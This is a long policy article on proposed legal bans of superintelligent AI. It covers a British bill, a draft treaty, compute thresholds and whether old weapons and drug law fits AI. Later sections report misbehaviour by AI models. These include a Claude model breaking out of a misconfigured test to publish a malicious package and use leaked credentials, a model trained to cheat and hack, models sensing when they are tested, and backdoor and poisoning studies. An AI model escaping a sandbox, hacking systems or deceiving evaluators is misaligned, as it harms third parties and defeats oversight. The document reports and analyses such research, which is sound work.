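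Under the draft, someone accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not defend themselves by showing that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The weapons treaties, by contrast, allow a chemist to keep a small amount of nerve agent for a peaceful purpose. The draft does give individuals a general defence, but only if they prove that they did not intend to take part in forbidden work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

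The rule on automated research could affect work far more ordinary than building superintelligence. An AI system counts as acting with "material autonomy" if it influences the goals or methods of AI research without a person's approval before each important stage. A team could let an AI suggest 50 experiments and then run the five that a scientist picked. If the team set out to let the AI choose and run all 50 overnight, the scientists could face life in prison, the same maximum sentence as people who build superintelligence.

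Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. After a conviction for building superintelligence, the court would also have to order that relevant model weights, data, equipment and research records be forfeited and normally destroyed.

Inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant, test a model and forbid the company from watching or recording the test. ControlAI calls these visits "challenge inspections", a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a model's skills were becoming a threat to national security, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law. To encourage honesty about accidents, the government would have to set up a scheme for people who report their own mistakes and can show that they took the required measures.

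The draft needs more editing. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, and the penalty for automated research refers to a subsection that doesn't exist. These errors are easy to fix, but they would matter in a law that carries life sentences.

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government won't support it but is "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. In a written answer in December 2025, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (*Artificial Intelligence*, Parallel Parliament, 2025).

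The bill is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an MP who isn't a minister. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says these very rarely become law because Parliament has little time to consider them. The Commons was due to give the bill a second reading, its first full debate, on Friday 13 November, but no debate or vote seems to have been reported. Such bills often go undebated, since a single MP's objection can block one that the House doesn't reach in time.

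### A treaty that limits training and research

Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft agreement relies on the United States and China to lead a coalition of countries. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the agreement would allow a training run of that size only if it were monitored.

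To enforce the limits, countries would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Someone could hide a small cluster but couldn't use it to train a large model quickly. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

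A limit on computing power gets weaker as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be matched within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over two years. The draft therefore also restricts the research that produces these improvements, which restricts science much more directly than a limit on training runs does.

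It calls this work Restricted Research and initially includes better training methods for the most advanced models, ways to train models across scattered or consumer computers, new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and more powerful AI chips. The technical body would divide it into Controlled Research, which governments would have to monitor, and Banned Research, which they would have to prohibit and prevent. Governments also couldn't help anyone else do Banned Research, whether by funding, hosting, publishing or teaching it.

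Suppose a mathematician invents a training method that needs half as much computation, and the technical body classes that kind of work as Banned Research. The mathematician might need only a laptop and some small experiments. Counting chips wouldn't detect this work, so the draft adds checks on people. Each country would track researchers in nearby fields, and inspectors would interview those who had worked on restricted topics. Auditors would be stationed inside the organisations most likely to break the rules.

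These checks would probably work better on a company with hundreds of engineers than on a mathematician working alone. They would also affect people who had done nothing wrong, since a scientist could face interviews just for having worked on a subject before governments banned it.

The draft is still changing. Scher called the project a work in progress in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the paper came out. An earlier version, published in September 2025 alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, worded its research restrictions more broadly. No government has adopted the proposal, and negotiators would have reason to narrow the restrictions further, since each government would be giving up research its own scientists and companies want to do.

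### Secret research and forbidden partners

Mark and Scher discuss a different approach for the United States, in which Congress could let the government classify dangerous findings, much as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear weapon designs. The mathematician could still work on a better training method, but would need permission to tell anyone about it. This would restrict communication, whereas the British bill and the draft treaty would also forbid some of the work itself.

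Scher worked on both papers, but their positions on publication are hard to reconcile. The treaty would require governments to stop people from teaching or publishing Banned Research, while Mark and Scher advise, on constitutional grounds, against blanket publication bans in the United States. If Congress tried to carry out the treaty, this requirement would be especially hard to defend.

Hawley's bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, has almost the opposite purpose from the others. Hawley introduced it in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors with a cheap and capable model. It would ban Americans from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with a range of Chinese organisations, and it would ban trade in AI technology between the two countries. Hawley argued that American money and data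 that go into Chinese AI will eventually be used against the United States.

Under this bill, an experiment in Boston could be legal with a French partner and illegal with a Chinese one. The fundamental research exclusion in export law would probably not exempt the experiment, because the bill targets the collaboration itself. The bill would not stop an American company from building superintelligence alone.

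Wilful violations of the trade ban could bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as under existing export law. Critics pointed out that "importing" Chinese AI might include downloading DeepSeek's model, which would make a very common practice among AI researchers a serious crime. Hawley may not have intended this. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January.

### Why do supporters want a ban?

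Supporters of the superintelligence bans think the possible harm is too great to let companies find out by experiment how dangerous superintelligence is. A member of the House of Lords asked the British government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prevent its development in the country (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Scher and colleagues argue that governments should act even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, a figure they attribute to other leading experts.

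Some people who build AI agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the American bill. Scholz, speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. We can infer little from their support about how many of their colleagues share the worry.

Sanders and Casar also cite recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models got into other companies' systems. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The announcement also lists the companies' earlier promises to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none has taken meaningful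 steps to keep them.

These accidents support rules on how companies test dangerous models more than a permanent ban on superintelligence. A proper sandbox might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The broken promises are a better argument for a ban, or at least for binding law, because a law can stop all companies at once, so none gives its competitors an advantage by stopping alone.

Some supporters of government action want less than this. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the issue but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". An advocate of the British measures, writing for PoliticsHome, had separately proposed a "kill switch" that would let the government shut down dangerous AI in an emergency. The main attraction of such a power, and also its main weakness, is that most research would remain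 legal until something went wrong.

### Would the research just move abroad?

Opponents say a ban would sacrifice American leadership and the benefits of better AI. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. His administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring licences before new models are released, though it includes some measures against security risks. Others worry about losing medical advances. One person who replied to Ansari's post said they had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because AI research might find a treatment in time.

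Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Smaller models could indeed still help to find drugs. Nobody knows how likely it is that a future model above the threshold would find a treatment that smaller ones couldn't, but if it would, patients would have to wait for that treatment or might never get it.

The most practical objection is that researchers will move to countries without a ban. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The same problem arises in Britain, which has much less influence over the rest of the world. ControlAI's draft applies to a project if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in the United Kingdom, so Google DeepMind's London staff could not escape it by renting a data centre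 in Texas. But if the company moved the whole team to California, British law would no longer cover it.

Stem-cell research gives this objection some support, because American scientists found private donors and foreign partners when the federal government limited funding. But the research itself stayed legal. A criminal ban in the United States would affect far more AI research than one in Britain, because so many of the leading companies are American. Some of their engineers would probably move abroad, but they couldn't move the companies' data centres.

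The bills treat a national ban as a first step. Sanders and Casar would have the new department work with the State Department on an international ban and use export controls to slow development elsewhere. The British draft would require ministers to convene international meetings at least twice a year and to seek a worldwide prohibition. These duties only require a government to try, so it could fulfil them completely while other countries continued development.

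Scher and colleagues go much further. Their draft agreement would let members respond to dangerous AI development outside the agreement, first with trade sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, or there was no time to try them, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or destroy its computers by military force. The threat of attack might deter a small country from hosting a banned project, but attacking a nuclear-armed state that refused to join could start a war.

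## How well do these precedents fit AI?

The draft bills and the draft treaty borrow from older law. Inspecting chips resembles inspecting nuclear sites, and classifying training methods would resemble the born-secret rule for bomb designs. Borrowing from these laws makes sense only if AI shares the features that made them workable. Five features matter most: whether inspectors can recognise the dangerous thing, whether making it takes a scarce material, how easily people can copy it, whether it has close substitutes, and whether lawmakers can define the harm before it happens.

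These questions have no single answer for AI, because an AI project combines physical objects (chips), files (model weights) and ideas about how to train a model (algorithms).

| | Recognisable? | Scarce physical input? | Easy to copy? | Close substitutes? | Harm definable in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned drugs | Yes, by chemical test | Usually not | No, someone must make each batch | Many | Mostly, but not for untested molecules |
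| Pathogens | Yes, by genetic sequence | No, a small sample is enough | Yes, they multiply | Some | Partly; experts dispute many experiments |
| Fissile material | Yes, by its radiation | Yes | No | Almost none | Yes |
| Encryption software | Yes, but it is just code | No | Yes, in seconds | Many | No, it depends on the user |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes, from very few factories | No | Larger numbers of weaker chips | Only by what they train |
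| Model weights | Yes, but their abilities are not visible | Only to create them | Yes, in hours | Other models | Partly, by testing |
| Training algorithms | Often not | No, though testing them takes chips | Yes | Many | Rarely |

### Chips, weights and algorithms

Chips are the part of AI most like fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A company needs thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and almost no company can make its own. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. Production records, export licences and inspections could therefore work for chips much as they do for nuclear material.

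But chips have far more harmless uses than plutonium does. An inspector who finds 10,000 of them learns little without knowing what they are being used for, including whether they are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Barnett, who works at MIRI, says the tools for this still need to advance beyond prototypes.

Weights are more like a pathogen, because a thief needs only one copy, just as one small sample of a pathogen is enough. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit office connection can copy in a little over two hours. The select agent rules would fit weights fairly well while only a few companies hold them, since a government could register those companies, check their staff and inspect their security.

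The rules would fit badly once a model has been released for download. Doctors can sometimes contain an outbreak, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are already free to download. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that they took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, several times the limit it proposes.

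A company that wanted to give up a dangerous model couldn't prove it had deleted every copy. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors could watch a country destroy its declared mustard gas, but inspectors who watched a company wipe a disk still wouldn't know whether other copies existed.

A training algorithm most resembles encryption software. It may fit on a page, and anyone who understands it can rewrite it. Nuclear secrecy is a weaker precedent, although a good algorithm, like a bomb design, matters because of what it helps other people build. A bomb design interests very few people and is useless without fissile material, while a method that halves the cost of training helps everyone who trains a model, including a hospital that wants software to read X-rays.

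Drug law fits worst, but it shows that people can evade a ban by switching to close substitutes. A list of banned model weights would be even easier to evade than a list of banned molecules, because a short round of extra training produces a different file with much the same abilities.

### Can a ban define the danger in advance?

Some campaigners define what they want to ban by its result, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a corporate lawyer argues that a rule defined only by the final harm can't take effect until the harm has happened, and that nobody would be left to enforce it after an extinction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all kinds of thinking.)

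A law can punish people for creating a risk, as laws against reckless driving do, but researchers still need to know beforehand which experiments are too risky. Suppose a team trains a model for twice as long as the last one and finds that the new model can copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. If the law banned outcomes like this, the team would learn that it had broken the law only after training the model.

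The lawyer wants clear numerical limits instead, and cites 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The post overstates what these numbers restrict. The first two are the amounts from which international inspectors assume someone could make a bomb, and a country may lawfully hold more under inspection. The missile figures come from an export control arrangement, which doesn't ban the missiles themselves. Still, anyone can check a weight or a range, and the numbers have lasted for decades because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year.

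For AI, the lawyer suggests limits based on abilities such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources or systematic deception. These limits are tied more closely to the danger than a count of operations. But a company has to train a model before anyone can test what it can do, and some models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* predicts that this awareness will increase.

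The lawyer would also hold companies strictly liable for breaking the rules, and cites American export law as a precedent. That precedent supports fines, but not prison, for people who did so unknowingly.

Training compute is the most obvious alternative because a company can calculate it before training starts. The lawyer expects companies to treat a compute limit the way multinationals treat tax law, complying with the wording while avoiding most of the effect. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, a company could stop at 9 × 10²³, then improve the model with better data and longer reasoning before each answer.

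### How quickly does a compute limit go out of date?

Even if every company obeyed a compute limit in good faith, the limit would weaken as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*t* = log 10 / log *r* years.

If the compute a model needs falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 2.1 years.

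Estimates of *r* range from about 3 to about 60. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier figure of 2.83. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22 (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75), based on how much algorithmic improvements have cut the price of running open models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a newer estimate of about 6, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the true figure could be ten or more. The estimate of about 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

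| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10²⁵ FLOP model fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.83-fold | 2.2 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.22-fold | 2 years (1.2 to 5.3) |
| Reported in *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Upper range in Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

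MIRI's estimate measures how quickly later developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. That is the right measure for a fixed limit. Matching an ability is also easier than reaching it first, because later developers can copy published methods and train on the stronger model's answers. However, the estimate depends on its author's subjective weights for different levels of capability, which makes it a weak basis for a law. The other estimates are uncertain too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly at models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale.

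A regulator could lower the limit every year, but the limit would soon apply to ordinary computers. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ after five years to keep the same capability out of reach. A single Nvidia H100 chip could reach the new limit in under four days. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, the chip would take about four months. A fixed limit would also affect more companies over time, because the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

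This arithmetic assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after the limit took effect, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms are useless without more compute, so progress stops when compute stops growing. The limit might therefore slow the efficiency gains that would otherwise make it obsolete. But the same paper predicts that researchers who face a lasting limit will get better at using small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

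### The sudden improvement of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, in this case in OpenAI's own code, so a lower score is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

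A company can lower the score with better algorithms or with more compute, so the faster fall doesn't mean that compute limits now go out of date seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case the steep fall may not last. Two broader measures of capability show no similar break. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

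METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research (thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If efficiency also began to improve twice as fast, a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed would become a 36-fold one, and the 10²⁵ model would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in less than eight months. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's models improved faster simply because the company got the benefit of large-scale training in reasoning about a year after OpenAI did.

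OpenAI wants developers to agree not to exceed certain limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until they have better ways to monitor their models. Unlike a compute limit, such a limit would not go out of date as algorithms become more efficient, because those gains improve the log-perplexity score directly. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called log-perplexity much better than compute alone for roughly this reason.

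But log-perplexity can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though its models became far more capable by learning to reason step by step. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Microsoft could report a comparable score for one of its models only because that model processes text in the same way as OpenAI's models and because OpenAI let Microsoft use its private test data. A regulator would need a shared test that companies couldn't train on.

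### What could inspectors find?

A large training run is hard to hide. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100 chips draw seven megawatts, not counting cooling. Barnett suggests that governments could look for such sites with satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply chain records. Detection is also easier because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But smuggled chips may leave no records, and governments may refuse to let rivals into military data centres.

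Small clusters become a problem if developers can link them. One of the 16-chip groups that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would need years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but a hundred of them, linked over the internet with no loss of efficiency, would need about 18 days. In practice they would lose some efficiency, but AI companies keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might disguise the transfers.

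Ideas are much harder to find, so the draft treaty relies on tracking and interviewing researchers. Barnett thinks this has some chance of working, because relatively few people can advance the most capable AI. A government that recruited many of them for a secret project might reveal its existence, as American physicists did when their papers on fission stopped appearing in journals. Interviews would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to take part.

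The fit also depends on whether a small team can make a big discovery without a big computer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed past research, ran some small tests, and found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, chip monitoring would also catch much of the most important work on algorithms.

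### What if an AI does the research?

Research laws assume that a person does the research. Drug officials ask for the scientist's CV, export officials ask for the recipient's nationality, and prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew. An AI agent has no CV or nationality, and it can't commit a crime. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that the law imposes duties on persons, so AI agents currently have none. A ban on dangerous research therefore has to apply to the people or company behind the agent.

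These precedents are sometimes easy to apply when an AI agent does the research. Someone who tells an agent to develop a banned training method is doing banned research with a tool, just as a chemist who programs a robot to make an illegal drug is making the drug. Possession offences also still apply, because a company holds whatever its agents produce.

Suppose instead that a company tells 1,000 AI agents to make its customer service model cheaper to run. Overnight, one of them invents and tests a training method that the law forbids, and mentions it on page 40 of a report that nobody reads. If the offence requires knowledge, nobody has committed it. If recklessness is enough, a conviction would be difficult the first time but much easier if it happened again. Only strict liability would clearly make the company liable the first time. Fines seem a reasonable penalty, but prison would be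 harsh for an engineer who had asked for something harmless.

Lawmakers could remove some of the doubt by making it an offence to carry out the research or to let a computer system carry it out without adequate supervision. The British superintelligence bill would go further by making any attempt to automate AI research a crime.

Barnett thinks restrictions aimed at human researchers would become far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Inspectors would have no researcher to interview about an idea that came from an AI. However, AI agents usually leave a record of their instructions, code and results, so an auditor with full access might learn more from the logs of an automated laboratory than from interviews at an ordinary one. That would work only if the company kept the logs and the agents recorded their work honestly.

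Inspectors could also look for the chips that the agents run on, but this gets difficult once the model has been trained. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, according to Barnett. A few chips would run only a small number of agents, but to find them inspectors would have to search for clusters that the draft treaty does not cover.

### Where the two sides disagree

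The best argument for relying on the older laws is that governments need only one ingredient that developers can't do without and inspectors can find. Chips currently meet that description, even if AI differs from plutonium in other ways. Drug law and encryption controls had no such ingredient, so their failures are weak evidence that chip controls would fail. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mutual distrust.

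The strongest argument against the nuclear comparison is that a rule-breaker can train a better model on the same chips each year, while plutonium doesn't become more useful over time. A finished model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much material makes a weapon, but nobody knows how much training makes a dangerous AI. A government that relied on the comparison could therefore inspect every large data centre and still miss a dangerous model.

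The case for the nuclear model seems stronger while training the most capable AI still takes thousands of chips. It will weaken if training keeps getting more efficient, and it was never strong for algorithms. How long it holds depends mostly on how fast efficiency would improve under a cap and how much AI research AI can do by itself, and the sides disagree about both.

The sides also differ over how close the competitors are. The draft treaty's supporting paper estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that in a joint pause someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The American lead may well be smaller now. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that Chinese AI could catch up quickly, and perhaps take the lead, if the United States stopped restricting China's access to chips. It nevertheless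 proposes offering China that access in return for a ban on AI that improves itself. If LawAI is right about the restrictions, chips are a bottleneck, but the United States would have to give up some of its lead to get the agreement.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a small lead makes an agreement harder to keep. Gan assumes that one country is six months behind the other when both pause, and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so two years later the same secret project would take less than six months. The leader would have less time to respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement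 is never worthwhile. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, including how much each country values the agreement, so they are not forecasts.

Developers who publish their weights create a different problem, because even a company that is a year behind can release a model that no government can withdraw. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, on the grounds that none is catastrophically dangerous. If that is true, a ban on larger training runs could still come in time. But Barnett also says nobody knows how to measure whether a model could start producing catastrophically dangerous successors on its own, so governments might not notice when a published model had made the ban too late.

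## How should the law treat experiments that create dangerous AI in order to study it?

Learning to recognise a dangerous AI model requires studying some, and safety researchers often make their own. They train a model to lie, cheat or sabotage its owner's work, then test whether other people can detect or remove the fault. They call the result a model organism, after the mice that biologists give diseases to. A law against dangerous AI could therefore criminalise research meant to prevent it.

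Researchers plant faults in models mainly to find out whether safety tests work. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is safe or the audit is bad. If a colleague has secretly planted a fault, the colleague can tell the auditor that the audit missed it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a public set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that researchers can use for such tests. It also describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained models to be secretly malicious and found that some of the deception survived safety training.

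Dangerous traits can also appear by accident. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave money-making tips that all involved theft and violence. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and can reproduce it in small models. In one experiment from *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, 90% of the bad answers from a model trained on extreme sports data were unrelated to sport.

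Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities try to find out the most a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network, without adding a bad trait to it. They often switch off the model's safeguards, because these would hide what it can do.

### Two studies from late 2026

AI companies screen training data for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an AI can find gaps in that screening faster than human testers. The researchers told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a screen similar to Anthropic's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. The test favoured the attacker, who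 would not normally be able to practise against the screen, and screening is only one of the company's defences.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training data that does little harm by itself can become harmful in a mixture. The researchers trained small models on "poisoned" examples alone, then on the same examples mixed with similar clean ones. The mixture created a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In one experiment, a model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of prompts with the trigger after training on the poisoned examples alone, and to 15.7% after training on a mixture. Without the trigger, the model behaved much as it had before.

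Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples show the model which feature of the prompt goes with the bad behaviour. Most people would have expected them to dilute the poisoned ones. The study covered only two small language models and an image classifier, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in the largest models.

An official who approved each dataset separately could miss this kind of backdoor. The two studies also show why it is hard to decide whether to publish such research, since both companies and attackers can learn from it what the companies' checks miss.

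### Is this like gain-of-function research?

Critics compare these experiments with gain-of-function research on pathogens. In both fields, scientists deliberately create something that could be dangerous if it escaped the laboratory. An accident could hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and a published method lets less careful people repeat the work.

The comparison with altered viruses is weak for small model organisms. Altering a flu virus to spread through the air gives it a new ability, whereas training a small model to lie usually just makes it more likely to misuse abilities it already had. Someone who wants a dishonest chatbot can already get one by telling an ordinary open model to lie. A leaked model also does nothing until somebody runs it, while an escaped virus spreads by itself.

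The case for restricting these experiments is stronger for the most capable models. Astral Codex Ten describes "Hacker Opus", a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained in August 2026 on the worst training tasks it could find, including ones that reward cheating. The model cheated and hacked its way through graded tasks. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task. Anyone who stole a model like this would have a capable hacker whose refusals could be bypassed in the same way.

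The best evidence of escape comes from capability tests. *Deviant Machines* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open. Each incident involved one copy of a model working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked login details to get into a security company's database. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company.

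These escapes closely resemble laboratory accidents, but the danger came from capable models and a badly configured network. The same network would probably have been harmless with a small model that could barely write a program. A law modelled on gain-of-function policy would therefore need to take account of how capable a model was, as well as whether researchers had made it worse.

### A hypothetical application of the older laws

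Suppose a team at a US university downloads an open model with 8 billion weights and trains it to deceive its users about whether it has finished a task. The team wants to publish its method and share the new weights with a partner in Brazil.

None of the older regimes covers this experiment as such. The university's ethics board would normally have to approve any test on human volunteers, but the team needs no federal licence to train the model. The table shows roughly what would happen if Congress extended each regime to the experiment.

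| Type of rule | Training the model | Publishing the method | Sending the weights to Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-style licence | Officials approve the scientist, the protocol and the storage | No permission needed | Export permit |
| Select-agent registration | Registered university, FBI checks on staff, approval for this type of experiment | No permission needed | Export licence |
| Export control | No permission needed, unless a foreign team member receives controlled technology | No permission needed | Licence, unless the team publishes the weights |
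| Restricted Data rule | Legal alone, but telling uncleared colleagues could be a crime | Could be a crime without declassification | Could be a crime without authorisation |
| Funding condition | Review or refusal if the money is federal; no restriction if it is private | No separate permission needed | Checks on the partner if federal money pays for its work |

A drug-style licence would work better for vetting researchers than for controlling the models they create. The lead scientist would submit a CV and a protocol, as for a Schedule I drug, and officials could reasonably ask why the team needs a deceptive model and who could steal it. But drug law also limits how much of a substance a laboratory may hold, and a similar limit would do little to control a file that anyone can copy in minutes.

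Select-agent registration would be more intrusive. Every student with access to the weights would need an FBI check. A student from a country the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism could not take part unless they were a permanent resident. That seems out of proportion for a model no more capable than the one anybody can download.

Export controls would be stricter on researchers who shared a dangerous model carefully than on those who published it. Researchers who sent the model's weights only to a partner in Brazil would need a licence, but they probably wouldn't need one to post the weights online for everyone, because export law exempts published material. Officials who extended export controls to model organisms (AI systems made dangerous in order to study them) would have to decide whether to keep that exemption.

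A Restricted Data rule would do the most damage to safety research. If it had covered ways of getting past safety checks, Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data made the poison stronger would have been secret as soon as they noticed it. They could have reported the finding to the government, but warning another AI company or checking the result with a colleague abroad might have been a crime.

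A funding condition would mainly affect universities. Anthropic could still make Hacker Opus with its own money, while a professor with a federal grant would have to wait for permission to make a much weaker model.

### What would a research licence have to specify?

The example suggests that lawmakers would have to create a new kind of licence rather than extend an existing one. The closest equivalent is Britain's planned authorisations for testing whether AI can make child abuse images, though they cover a much narrower subject.

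The hardest choice is probably which models to exempt. An obvious answer is to exempt small training runs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If the university team trains its model on 10 million tokens, it needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

One Nvidia H100 chip could do the university team's training in about 20 minutes. But if the original model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, that took 9.6 × 10²³ operations, two million times as many as the team's training. If regulators counted the original training when deciding who needs a licence, the team would need one, and so would every hospital that adapts the same model to summarise patients' notes. If they counted only the new training, they might exempt a company that gave its most powerful model a dangerous trait,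 since a short round of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

A better exemption would let researchers work without a licence if anyone can already download the starting model and the new training isn't meant to make it more capable. Researchers could check the first condition in a minute. The second is harder to prove because it depends on purpose, but a protocol written before the experiment would be good evidence.

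The licence requirement should also apply only to faults that researchers plant deliberately. Because of emergent misalignment, a team that trains a model on old bird names could accidentally give it 19th-century attitudes. If the law required a licence for *having* a misaligned model, that team would be guilty as soon as training finished.

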